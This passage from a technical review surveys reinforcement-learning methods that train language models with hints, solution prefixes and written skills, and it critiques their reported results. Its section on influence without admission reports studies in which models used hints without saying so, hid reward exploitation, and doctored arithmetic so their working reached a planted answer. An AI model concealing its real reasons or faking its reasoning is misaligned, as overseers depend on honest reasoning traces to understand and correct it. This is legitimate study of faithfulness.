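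| Nothing | 80.4% | 4,321 | 69.4% | 609 |
| Outline | 86.7% | 2,792 | 68.3% | 554 |

Compared with an empty block, the outline raised QwQ's accuracy by 6.3 points and shortened its responses by about a third. But the distilled model lost about as much accuracy with the outline as with the empty block.

On the 2024 AIME, the distilled model scored 68.9% with its own reasoning, 43.3% with an empty block and 20.1% with the outline. It wrote about 9,000 tokens after an empty block but only 2,100 after an outline, so the outline probably led it to skip necessary work. QwQ scored 70.0% with its own reasoning, 40.0% with an empty block and 75.6% with the outline. With only 30 problems, QwQ's small gain from the outline over its own reasoning is not reliable, but the large differences are harder to attribute to chance.

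Liu and colleagues attribute the contrast to training. They argue that reinforcement learning teaches a model to judge whether it has reasoned enough, while distillation teaches it to imitate a format. Their evidence is consistent with this, but it includes only one model trained with reinforcement learning. The results with outlines from the smallest model are also less informative than they look, because that model often declined to write an outline and the reasoning model then thought as usual.

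### Hint reliance

All these tests require new attempts, and on hard problems the unaided attempts may all fail. Xia and colleagues propose a measure that needs only the responses a model has already written with the hint. For a response τ, its *hint reliance* is

ρ(τ) = log P(τ | problem, hint) − log P(τ | problem).

A response's reliance on a hint is its log-probability with the hint in the prompt minus its log-probability without it. Each log-probability comes from running the finished response through the model and adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. A reliance of 0 means the response is equally probable either way. A reliance of 0.7 means the hint makes it about twice as probable.

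This measure has an exact relationship to unaided accuracy. Let pₕ be the probability that the model solves the problem with the hint, and p the probability that it does so without. The probability of a particular correct response is the probability of being correct, multiplied by the probability of that response among the correct ones:

P(τ | problem, hint) = pₕ × P(τ | problem, hint, correct)

P(τ | problem) = p × P(τ | problem, correct)

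Dividing the first line by the second and taking logarithms gives

ρ(τ) = log(pₕ/p) + log [P(τ | problem, hint, correct) / P(τ | problem, correct)].

Now average over the correct responses that the model writes with the hint. The term log(pₕ/p) is the same for all of them. The average of the other term is, by definition, a KL divergence D between the correct responses with the hint and the correct responses without it:

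average reliance = log(pₕ/p) + D.

A KL divergence is never negative, so average reliance is at least log(pₕ/p). Rearranging gives a lower bound on unaided accuracy:

p ≥ pₕ × exp(−average reliance).

Suppose a problem has only two correct responses. With the hint, the model writes the first with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.1, so pₕ = 0.5. Without the hint, each has probability 0.1, so p = 0.2. The first response has a reliance of log 4 = 1.39 and the second has 0. The first makes up 80% of the correct hinted responses, so average reliance is 1.11. The rise from p to pₕ contributes log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 of this, and the shift towards the first response contributes the other 0.19. The bound is p ≥ 0.5 × exp(−1.11) = 0.16, slightly below the true value of 0.2.

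With pₕ = 0.5, an average reliance of 0.7 guarantees an unaided accuracy of at least about 0.25. The guaranteed accuracy falls exponentially as reliance grows, and reliance can become large in long responses. If the hint makes each token only 1% more probable, the reliance is about 0.01 per token. Over 2,000 tokens this adds up to 20, and the guaranteed accuracy falls to 0.5 × exp(−20), or about one in a billion.

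### What the bound leaves open

A model can show high reliance on a hint it doesn't need. The divergence D can be large because the hint changes the wording or the choice of method, even if the model solves the problem just as often without it. Xia and colleagues encountered this when they introduced hints with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you". The model then began responses with phrases like "Given the hint", which are very unlikely when the prompt contains no hint. They switched to placing the hint after the problem without an introduction.

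A hint that substantially raises the model's accuracy can't have total reliance near zero. For example, if it raises accuracy from 1% to 50%, average reliance must be at least log 50 ≈ 3.9. A training method that uses reliance therefore has to balance it against how much the hint helps.

Because total reliance grows with length, Xia and colleagues divide each response's reliance by its number of tokens. The bound does not apply to this normalised score. In the 2,000-token example the score is 0.01, and putting 0.01 into the formula would give a guarantee of 0.495 instead of one in a billion. A 200-token response with a score of 0.1 has the same total reliance, 20, but looks ten times more dependent on the hint. Only experiments can show whether the normalised score is still useful for ranking hints.

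The bound also applies only to the current model, not to the model after a training update, which changes the probabilities both with and without the hint. Xia and colleagues argue that practising a correct response is more likely to improve unaided performance if the response was already plausible without the hint. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it does not follow from the bound.

### HiLL: training a model to write hints

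Xia and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a method called HiLL, which trains two models together. The *reasoner* solves problems, and the *hinter*, initially Qwen3-4B-Instruct, writes hints for it. Each training step works as follows:

1. The reasoner attempts each problem eight times without a hint. If any attempt succeeds, the problem goes into the update as usual.
2. If all eight fail, the hinter receives the problem, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, and writes four hints.
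3. The reasoner makes eight attempts with each valid hint. A hint is invalid if it has the wrong format, makes the prompt too long, or reveals the final answer or a key calculation. The hinter receives a reward of −0.2 for an invalid hint.
4. Each valid hint earns a reward for producing a mixture of right and wrong answers, reduced according to its reliance.
5. The attempts with the best hint replace the eight failures, provided that its reward is positive. GRPO then updates both models.

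If a fraction f of the eight hinted attempts succeeds, the reward for a valid hint is

(1 − f⁸ − (1 − f)⁸) × exp(−max(score, 0)/T),

where the score is the normalised reliance, averaged over the correct attempts, and T is 0.3. The first factor is the earlier formula for the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers. The second factor favours hints whose correct responses would be plausible without them.

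The two hints for the geometry problem show the trade-off. The strategic hint led to one success in eight attempts, which gives a first factor of 0.66. The hint that lays out the coordinates led to three, which gives 0.98. If the two had been compared directly, the strategic hint would have ranked higher only if its score were at least 0.12 per token lower than the other's. When only one attempt succeeds, the estimate of reliance comes from a single response.

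Xia and colleagues trained two reasoners, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for 500 steps on 15,000 mathematics problems, then tested both without hints, averaging over 16 answers per problem. The table compares HiLL with ordinary GRPO and with a version of HiLL that omits the second factor of the reward. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

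| Test (accuracy, %) | Llama: GRPO | Llama: HiLL without reliance | Llama: HiLL | Qwen: GRPO | Qwen: HiLL without reliance | Qwen: HiLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 13.5 | 14.4 | 15.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 29.5 | 32.5 | 34.8 | 55.5 | 60.5 | 63.0 |
| MATH-500 | 52.1 | 56.7 | 57.7 | 79.2 | 80.5 | 81.8 |
| Minerva Math | 20.5 | 21.6 | 21.7 | 39.1 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
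| OlympiadBench | 21.8 | 22.4 | 23.2 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| Average, mathematics | 21.9 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 26.3 | 28.0 | 27.8 | 37.2 | 38.6 | 40.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.8 | 41.0 | 42.7 | 57.6 | 59.9 | 61.6 |

Before training, the mathematics averages were 17.8% for Llama and 37.8% for Qwen. HiLL also did better on average than three other methods that use outside help:

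- SAGE, in which the model writes its own hints from the reference solution, reached 23.9% and 42.3%.
- Scaf-GRPO, which takes hints from an external teacher model, reached 21.5% and 41.0%.
- LUFFY, which replaces one attempt in each group with a response from DeepSeek-R1, reached 14.7% and 41.7%.

The reliance factor added 0.9 points to the mathematics average for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen, and it improved 14 of the 16 individual results. Reliance stayed low during training with the factor but climbed steadily without it. The factor also made the hints shorter and less mathematical. On Llama, Xia and colleagues tried three values of T, which controls the strength of the penalty. All three beat the version without the factor. A stronger penalty lowered reliance but rescued fewer failed groups.

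These results support using reliance as a training signal, but the evidence is limited. Xia and colleagues tested the models every 50 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best benchmark accuracy, which inflates the scores. They took the results for the competing methods from the SAGE paper instead of running those methods themselves. HiLL also took 3.8 times as long per step as GRPO on Llama and 2.6 times as long on Qwen, so the two methods did not use equal compute.

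Comparing results with and without the reliance factor avoids most of these problems, but a difference of about one point could be due to the random seed if the training runs are not repeated. The comparison also cannot show whether low reliance itself helped or whether shorter, more general hints did. A third version that rewarded short hints directly would help separate these explanations.

A hint with low reliance can still leak the answer, as one published example shows. The problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezium with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The full version of HiLL produced a hint that mentioned "a result just above 25", and the answer is exactly 25. A hint can nearly give away the answer without making any individual step of the solution much more probable, so a score that averages over every token will barely change.

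### Influence without admission

Checking whether a model's chain of thought mentions the hint is easier but unreliable, because a hint can influence an answer without being mentioned. In Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment, one prompt presented the correct answer as restricted data that someone had forgotten to delete. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on AIME from 17.5% to 70.8%, yet only 3.1% of its responses acknowledged the hint. The hint must have influenced about half of the responses, so nearly all of the responses it influenced did not acknowledge it.

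The form of the hint changes how often models acknowledge it. When the professor's correct answer was a plain number, Gemini acknowledged it in 10.6% of responses on GSM-Hard. When the hint was an arithmetic expression that the model had to evaluate, the rate was 92.0%, although accuracy was slightly lower. A model can use a plain number without mentioning it, but it usually works out an expression in its chain of thought. The use of partial solutions may therefore be easier to see in the written reasoning than the use of bare answers.

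*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. It tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with no hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Among these, the acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across hint types, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

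The rates depend on who or what judges the text. Three automatic methods gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 points on the same 10,276 cases. Moderate differences between models in separate studies may therefore come from the judges. Word lists are especially unreliable when the hint is correct, because the right answer appears in a good solution whether or not the model used the hint. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a detector that searches for references to a professor, a clue or confidential data. It counts the hinted value, along with wording that attributes it to a source, only when the hint is wrong.

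Where the judge looks matters too. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words separately in the thinking block and the final response. Among 10,506 cases where the model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested, the words appeared:

- only in the thinking block in 55.4% of cases;
- in both places in 32.4%;
- in neither in 11.8%;
- only in the final response in 0.5%.

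None of the 819 final responses from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, contained any of the listed words, but 93.0% of its thinking blocks did. These figures are approximate because the word lists miss paraphrases and include common terms, such as "pattern" and "source", that can appear for unrelated reasons. The cases may also include questions where the model would have chosen the same wrong option without a hint.

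Most of this research uses misleading hints, while the hints in training are meant to help. Models may acknowledge helpful hints even less often. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. He also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that models that learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

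Training can change how often a model follows a hint independently of how often it admits doing so. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dhoot reports testing four successive checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 on 100 questions, with 20 attempts at each. The prompt included a wrong answer disguised as metadata. The model followed this hint in about 10% of attempts after pretraining and nearly twice as often after supervised fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning, it concealed the influence in 43% of the cases where it followed the hint, the lowest rate of the four checkpoints. The next stage, training on preferences between pairs of responses, slightly reduced how often the model followed the hint but raised the concealment rate above 50%. After the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model followed the hint least often, and its concealment rate was about the same as after preference training.

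A high concealment rate can reflect the format of a model's responses rather than hidden reasons. Dhoot found that the pretrained checkpoint had the highest rate mostly because of format. Some responses contained no reasoning, some gave the answer before the reasoning, and most repeated the question at great length without discussing the metadata. In about 42% of the preference-trained checkpoint's concealed cases, however, the model changed a constant, a sign or an arithmetic step so that its working led to the hinted answer. A reader who saw only that working would have taken the answer for an ordinary mistake.

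Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that it influenced the answer either. The final checkpoint often pointed out the planted answer and then rejected it. An experimenter still has to run the same problem without the hint to know whether it mattered.

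## Does reinforcement learning with hints improve performance without them?

Reinforcement learning with hints usually raises a model's accuracy on problems given without hints. However, the gain is often only a few points larger than from the same training without hints, and some methods leave the model worse than if it had never seen a hint. The outcome depends on how training uses the hints.

### Learning to finish a correct solution

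Setlur and colleagues call their method PrefixRL. It gives a model the opening of a correct solution, or *prefix*, and trains it to do the rest:

1. Sample solutions to each hard problem from the starting model until one is correct.
2. Cut this solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and attach each of the three prefixes to a copy of the problem.
3. Have the model complete each prefixed problem several times, and also attempt the original problem from scratch.
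4. Reward correct final answers and update the model as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but exclude (or "mask") the tokens of the prefix.

Masking the prefix helps keep training stable. The model may need hundreds of attempts to find a correct solution, so it would almost never write the same text again. Training it directly on such unlikely text can cause erratic updates. When Setlur and colleagues added the complete solutions to ordinary reinforcement learning as extra attempts, the updates spiked in size and training collapsed.

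The strongest competing method applied supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions, then reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues compared it with PrefixRL on 1,000 problems that a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all 512 attempts. They matched total compute, including the compute used to find the solutions. PrefixRL needed about half as much compute to reach the same training accuracy. Its final accuracy on the original training problems was 45 points higher with Llama and 30 points higher with Qwen3-4B. On the 2025 AIME, which was not in the training data, Llama's pass@1 was 12 points higher with PrefixRL than with the competing method.

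Fine-tuning on only one solution per problem made the model's choices much less random, so it explored less in later attempts. Pass@64 began to fall after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues expect that a much larger set of solutions would avoid this but require more resources up front. The comparison therefore favours prefixes when correct solutions are scarce, but it doesn't show which method is better when they are plentiful.

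The solutions don't have to come from the model itself. Llama learned about as well from prefixes that Qwen3-4B had written.

### Training only on prefixed problems

A quarter of the prompts in PrefixRL's main recipe are original problems, without prefixes. Once the model starts to solve some of these, it learns directly from its correct solutions, so results from this recipe cannot show whether training with prefixes alone is enough to improve performance without them. In a separate experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained the model only on problems with prefixes in a fixed range of lengths, then tested it with prefixes of every length, including none.

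Accuracy without prefixes still rose. When the training range included fairly short prefixes, accuracy improved first near the lengths used in training, then with shorter prefixes, and finally on the original problems. When the range contained only very long prefixes, accuracy on the original problems took longer to improve, but the gain was measurable after 800 steps. Setlur and colleagues call this effect *back-generalisation*.

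Practice with a prefix can affect unaided attempts because the same weights process both. To see what carried over, Setlur and colleagues trained a model on prefixes of a single problem and counted how often it mentioned particular theorems. More than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in almost 90% of its completions. During training, the model gradually replaced it with Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of its completions at the start. Its attempts at the original problem, without a prefix, changed in the same way. The model was therefore not simply learning to copy the prefix, although this evidence comes from only two problems.

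The supplied text has to be relevant. In another experiment, the prompt contained one problem with its solution, and the model had to solve a different problem. When both problems needed the same strategy, training raised pass@4 to 63% on the practised problem and to 60% on the one shown only as a worked example. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the practised problem alone reached 18% on that problem and had little effect on the other. An unrelated example gave no such benefit.

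All these experiments tested models on problems from their training prompts. Adding a prefix to a problem doesn't change its answer, so the models may have remembered some answers instead of learning how to find them.

### A matched control on new problems

QuestA, the method of Li and colleagues, also trains only on problems with hints, which are the openings of worked solutions. The tests use competition problems without hints. As a control, Li and colleagues trained the same model, Nemotron-1.5B, on the same problems without hints. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 answers per problem.

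| Model | Accuracy without hints |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.14% |
| Control, 2,000 steps | 60.44% |
| Trained with hints, 1,100 steps | 61.05% |
| Trained with hints, 2,000 steps | 63.26% |

When tested without hints, the model trained with them gained 10.12 points, 2.82 of which came from the hints. It beat the control on all five benchmarks and matched the control's average in about half as many steps.

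The effect of the hints depended on how much of each solution they contained. In the run that reached 63.26%, the model received half of each solution for the first 100 steps and a quarter for the remaining 1,900. In another run, the model received half of each solution throughout and reached only 60.26%, slightly below the control.

Showing the model a quarter of the solution helped surprisingly little. Before training, Li and colleagues had the model attempt about 26,000 problems eight times each. It failed all eight attempts on 3,812 problems without a hint, 3,155 with a quarter of the solution and 143 with half. In the better run, the model therefore trained mostly on problems that were almost as hard as the originals. It is unclear from these two runs whether the advantage came from the weaker hints or from changing their strength during training.

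The model trained with hints also had a higher pass@k than the control at every k, while the control's advantage over the starting model shrank as k grew. Before training with hints, the model failed to solve five of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME in 32 attempts each. After training, it failed to solve two. On the 2025 AIME, the number fell from six to three. Training without hints might also have made some of these problems solvable, since these counts compare the model trained with hints only with the starting model.

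Li and colleagues suggest that the hardest problems produce no updates without hints, so training concentrates on problems that have already become fairly easy. The model then becomes overconfident and its answers become less varied. With hints, the hard problems can still contribute to training.

### What the theory guarantees

Setlur and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding prefixed problems to the originals does not change the goal of training. A *policy* assigns a probability to every possible response, so a model with particular weights is one policy. Let J be the expected number of original problems that a policy solves, and P the expected number of prefixed problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise J, and PrefixRL trains it to maximise P + J.

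The theorem assumes that every supplied solution is correct and that some policy in the model class (the policies the network can represent) would write exactly these solutions with probability 1. Under these assumptions, every policy that maximises P + J also maximises J.

With 3,000 prefixed problems and 1,000 originals, P + J cannot exceed 4,000. The policy that writes the supplied solutions reaches this limit because it solves every original and correctly completes every prefix. Any other policy that maximises P + J must therefore also reach 4,000, which requires solving all 1,000 originals.

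The reverse does not hold. A policy could solve every original problem by its own method and still fail to complete an unfamiliar prefix.

The theorem also describes only the best possible policies, while a real training run stops before it reaches one. Consider two imperfect policies:

| | Prefixed problems solved | Original problems solved | P + J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2,700 of 3,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 2,800 |
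| Policy B | 2,100 of 3,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 2,600 |

Policy A has the higher total, although policy B solves five times as many original problems. A finite training run could therefore move from B to A, improving its training objective while its accuracy without hints falls. If no policy in the model class could solve every problem, a policy like A might be the best available under that objective.

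The theorem does not cover training on prefixed problems alone. If the objective omits J, a policy that solves every prefixed problem but fails every original problem is also optimal. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain back-generalisation.

They do prove a separate result about finite training, which bounds the gap between the trained policy and the best one. The bound shrinks as the numbers of updates and attempts grow. But this result applies to a different algorithm, which can cut a solution at any token, including the very start, and half of the time inserts the solution's next token before the model continues. This lets it test each step of the solution and learn the steps in reverse order. The practical version of PrefixRL uses three fixed cuts per problem, none in the first 40% of the solution. It never tests the supplied steps in that opening part,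 so the model has to work out that part on its own.

### Why practice with a prefix might carry over

Qu and colleagues propose an explanation based on their method, POPE, which trains on equal numbers of original problems and problems guided by a prefix of a human solution. For each problem, they try several prefix lengths and use the shortest that lets the starting model succeed at least once. They note that POPE may violate the assumption that some policy in the model class can produce the supplied solutions, so they look for an explanation in how models reason.

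In the geometry problem from earlier, placing A at (a, 0) and B at (a + 1, 0) reaches a useful intermediate state. An unaided model may occasionally choose these coordinates but then fail at the algebra, so it earns no reward and training does not reinforce the choice. Practice with the prefix teaches the model to finish from this state. The next unaided attempt that reaches it is then likely to succeed, and training reinforces the whole attempt, including the choice of coordinates.

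For gains from guided attempts to carry over to unaided ones, unaided attempts must sometimes reach states that guided attempts have also reached. The model is unlikely to produce a human-written prefix on its own, but Qu and colleagues argue that backtracking creates the necessary overlap. Reasoning models often restate a problem, check earlier steps or start again. When a guided attempt does this, the model works in its own words from a point closer to the original problem. Succeeding from there teaches it to continue from a state it could plausibly reach alone. They think of a state as the model's internal representation rather than the exact text, so attempts with different wording can still overlap.

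POPE normally tells the model to identify the steps in the partial solution and then continue. In another run, the prompt instead told the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to those steps. The model then solved more problems with guidance, but its pass@32 without guidance was lower than under the usual instructions, so a developer who looked only at guided performance would have chosen the worse method.

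This result supports the overlap account, but another mechanism could produce it. The update excludes the human prefix but includes everything the model writes, even if it repeats part of the prefix. A successful attempt that restates "A is at (a, 0)" therefore trains the model to write that step. The changed instructions stop the model from restating such steps as well as from backtracking, so the experiment cannot show whether overlap itself matters or whether the model learns to write the missing steps.

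Setlur and colleagues doubt that transfer happens only because the model finds an opening by itself and then adds an ending it has practised. In their experiments on single problems, the early part of unaided attempts changed along with the guided completions, even though they trained the model only on text after a long prefix. They attribute this to internal representations that guided and unaided attempts share.

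### How much guidance adds on AIME and HMMT

To measure POPE's benefit, Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with and without guidance on three sets of problems. The table gives pass@1 without guidance on the hard training problems, the 2025 AIME and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The starting model scored 0.6% on the hard problems, 48.1% on AIME and 29.1% on HMMT.

| Training problems | Hard set: control | Hard set: POPE | AIME: control | AIME: POPE | HMMT: control | HMMT: POPE |
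|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6% | 15.5% | 49.6% | 53.1% | 31.0% | 37.8% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% | 57.2% | 58.8% | 37.2% | 38.1% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% | 61.9% | 62.0% | 37.0% | 40.5% |

POPE scored higher than the control in every comparison, but often only slightly. With 256 easy problems in the mixture, POPE raised AIME accuracy by more than 10 points over the starting model, but the control improved almost as much, so guidance contributed only 1.6 points. With 1,000 easy problems, guidance contributed almost nothing on AIME. The gains on HMMT, which is usually harder, ranged from 0.9 to 6.8 points. On tests this small, a difference of one or two points could easily be noise.

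The effect is much clearer on the hard training problems. Adding 1,000 easy problems cut accuracy on the hard set from 13.6% to 2.2% without guidance, but only from 15.5% to 14.0% with it. Qu and colleagues attribute the loss to *ray interference*, in which training improves performance where the model already earns rewards, and these updates can hold back progress on other problems. Guidance lets the model earn rewards on the hard problems too.

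How training used the human solutions mattered more than access to them. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on complete human solutions, its AIME accuracy fell to 33.9%, well below its starting level.

### Giving hints only after failure

The prefixes in PrefixRL and POPE are chosen before training starts, so a model may keep receiving help it no longer needs. In SAGE, a model writes its own hints from a reference solution, and whether it gets one is determined during training. The basic rule is to add a hint only when every attempt in a group gets the same reward, since GRPO then learns nothing from the problem (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*).

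The working algorithm is slightly narrower, adding hints when every attempt fails but not when every attempt succeeds, since the model needs no help there. The model first attempts the problem alone. If no attempt is correct, it reads the reference solution, writes a short plan and tries again with that plan in the prompt. It can move through three levels of increasingly informative hints, stopping as soon as one attempt succeeds. All attempts in a group have the same hint, so GRPO compares attempts that received the same help.

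SAGE's average lead over GRPO in mathematics, already seen with Llama-3.2-3B (2.0 points) and Qwen2.5-7B (1.2 points), was 1.3 points with Qwen3-4B. Liao and colleagues also counted the training problems that never produced a correct attempt:

| Model | GRPO | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.3% | 1.0% |

The weakest model had the most unsolved problems and gained the most, as we would expect if hints help by making those problems usable for training. Qwen3-4B fits this explanation less well, because its average rose by 1.3 points even though only about 45 more of its 15,000 training problems became usable. Hints may have helped on problems that the model rarely solved under GRPO, or the gain may be partly noise.

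SAGE also took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, because failed groups required new hints and new attempts. A faster version chooses each problem's hint level from its success rate in the previous pass through the data. It took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and scored 0.4 points below the full method.

On a set of very hard problems, Liao and colleagues found that hints the current model wrote during training worked better than hints the starting model had written in advance. Preparing ten hints per problem instead of one raised average accuracy by 0.9 points, and writing new hints during training raised it by another 2.0. The researchers suggest that the current model's hints better suit its changing ability. The model also used hints less as training went on, because it increasingly succeeded without them.

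### Should the update include the hint?

After a model writes a successful attempt with a hint, training can make that attempt more probable given the problem and the hint, or given the problem alone. The second option trains the model directly for use without hints, but text written with a hint may be very improbable without it. Xia and colleagues' hint reliance measure captures this problem.

SAGE keeps the hint in the prompt when it updates the model. When Liao and colleagues left it out of the update, average accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.5%. They explain that the update then no longer matches the prompt that produced the attempts, which makes training less stable.

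Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) chose the opposite design for HINT, the method in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*. HINT also gives the model a hint and another try only after every attempt has failed, but it calculates the update as if the hint had not been in the prompt. To limit the resulting instability, it gives less weight to groups whose updates would change the model's probabilities too much or too unevenly. The weighting raised the average on four mathematics tests from 42.1% to 42.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, from 32.2% to 33.8% with Qwen2.5-3B and from 12.1% to 12.8% with Llama-3.1-8B.

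The two sets of experiments used different models, problems and hints, so they do not show which design is better. But they suggest that leaving the hint out of the update is risky unless something compensates for the mismatch.

### Strategic hints or partial solutions?

Unlike PrefixRL, POPE and QuestA, HINT uses hints that suggest an approach without revealing any part of the solution. Wang and colleagues argue that partial solutions let a model earn rewards by completing a solution whose approach was already chosen. In their experiment with partial solutions, reward rose rapidly during training while unaided accuracy on MATH-500 stalled. The reward did not reflect the stall because it measured only aided performance.

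They also compared HINT with BREAD, a method that adjusts the length of a solution prefix until some attempts succeed and others fail. With Qwen2.5-7B, BREAD and ordinary GRPO both averaged 39.9% on the four mathematics tests, while GRPO with strategic hints averaged 42.1%. On the other two models, BREAD beat GRPO by 1.2 to 1.4 points, but strategic hints did better than both.

HINT's advantage was largest on hard problems. On the most difficult of the five levels in MATH-500, HINT solved 66.4% of the 134 problems, 11 more than either GRPO or BREAD (58.2% each). On the two easiest levels, every method scored above 92% and BREAD was slightly ahead. A strategy may help more when a problem has many possible approaches, but BREAD and HINT also update the model differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the kind of hint.

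Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ADHint*, trace some failures of partial solutions to how training combines attempts with and without hints. Some methods put both in one GRPO group. Suppose one of four unaided attempts and all four hinted attempts succeed. In a combined group, every correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.77, so four fifths of the positive weight goes to hinted attempts. In separate groups, the single unaided success would get +1.73 and the hinted successes would get zero.

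When Zhang and colleagues used combined groups, the reward for hinted attempts rose steadily while the reward for unaided attempts collapsed. Benchmark scores fell much less. In their ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, combining the groups lowered average pass@1 from 58.6% to 57.7%. Such a small drop suggests the model could still reason without hints, unless the tested checkpoint came from before the collapse.

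Their own method, ADHint, still uses solution prefixes, but it controls their influence in several ways:

- It gives longer prefixes to problems on which more of the unaided attempts fail.
- It increases the weight of unaided successes when they are rarer than hinted ones, and penalises failures more heavily if they occurred with a hint.
- It trains on the prefix tokens, unlike PrefixRL, but reduces their weight when the model's uncertainty about them differs greatly from its uncertainty about its own continuation.
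- It ignores the prefix tokens when the attempt does worse than average, so that the update does not discourage correct steps.

On six benchmarks with images, averaged without hints, the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were:

| Method | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no hints | 56.5% |
| ADHint | 58.6% |
| GHPO | 51.8% |
| HintGRPO | 43.7% |
| StepHint | 25.6% |

Zhang and colleagues tested GHPO, HintGRPO and StepHint, which all use partial solutions, and all three did worse than training without hints. The solutions averaged 3,100 tokens, while earlier work with these methods had typically used a few hundred. Some runs crashed, and their scores come from the last checkpoint before the crash. The comparison is therefore better evidence that these methods can fail on long solutions than that partial solutions are harmful in general.

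Too much help was one likely cause. Training rewards rose above 0.9 with GHPO and HintGRPO, suggesting that the hints left the models little to work out. ADHint performed best when its prefixes covered at most 20% of a solution. PrefixRL succeeded with prefixes of 40% to 80%, but it used them on problems that its model had failed hundreds of times.

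## Does withdrawing guidance gradually work better than keeping it?

A model that trains only with guidance is never rewarded for acting without it. Suppose two agents both complete 90% of household tasks when a written skill is in the prompt. Without the skill, the first still completes 90% because it has learned the tasks, while the second completes only 30% because it has learned to follow the skill. If every training attempt includes the skill, both agents earn an average reward of 0.9, so training does not favour either. If half of the attempts leave the skill out, the averages are 0.9 and 0.6, so training favours the first.

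Permanent guidance doesn't always create dependence. PrefixRL improved unaided accuracy without any withdrawal schedule, even when every training problem came with part of a solution. But dependence is common enough that developers have found a use for it. In inoculation prompting, a technique from 2025, they train with an instruction that requests an unwanted trait shown in the training data, then remove the instruction after training. Tan and colleagues, for example, trained a model on answers in capitalized Spanish, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model still used capitals but answered in English. The instruction had already made Spanish answers likely, so training did little to change the model's default language. A supplied skill that already produces the right actions may limit learning in the same way.

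### Shrinking the allowance to zero

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, trained agents with written skills and removed the skills in stages. A typical skill tells an agent that is holding a dirty object to go straight to the nearest sink and clean it. For ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, the skills fill six files. The schedule limits how many files the agent can see. With N files and K stages, the allowance in stage s is

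M = N(K − s)/(K − 1), rounded up.

With six files and three stages, the allowance is 6, then 3, then 0. Within this limit, the method keeps the files that currently help most:

1. Before training, match each file to a group of validation tasks that call for its skills.
2. Every 10 training steps, test the agent on each group with and without skills. The difference in success is the file's benefit.
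3. Discard files with no benefit, rank the rest, and keep the best ones up to the allowance.
4. Continue reinforcement learning with those files in the prompt.

The measured benefit rose early in training, as the agent learned to follow the skills, and fell towards zero later.

Lu and colleagues tried several schedules on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that takes text and images. The table gives its success on ALFWorld.

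| Files allowed in each stage | With skills | Without skills | Change on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 86.3% | 87.9% | +1.6 |
| 6, 3, 0, including files with no benefit | 81.6% | 78.9% | −2.7 |
| 6, 3, 0, files chosen at random | 76.6% | 62.9% | −13.7 |
| 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 70.3% | 71.1% | +0.8 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 85.9% | 72.6% | −13.3 |
| 0, 0, 0 | not reported | 78.9% | not reported |

The last row is the matched control, an agent that never saw a skill. The agent trained on the main schedule scored 9.0 points higher than the control, while one trained with a constant allowance of six files scored 6.3 points lower. A third agent, which was always shown every file during training, lost 12.3 points when the skills were removed.

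The dependence was mostly in a few kinds of task. Under the constant allowance, removing the skills cut success at heating objects from 95.2% to 25.8% and at cooling them from 74.1% to 36.7%, while success at cleaning objects rose from 97.0% to 100%.

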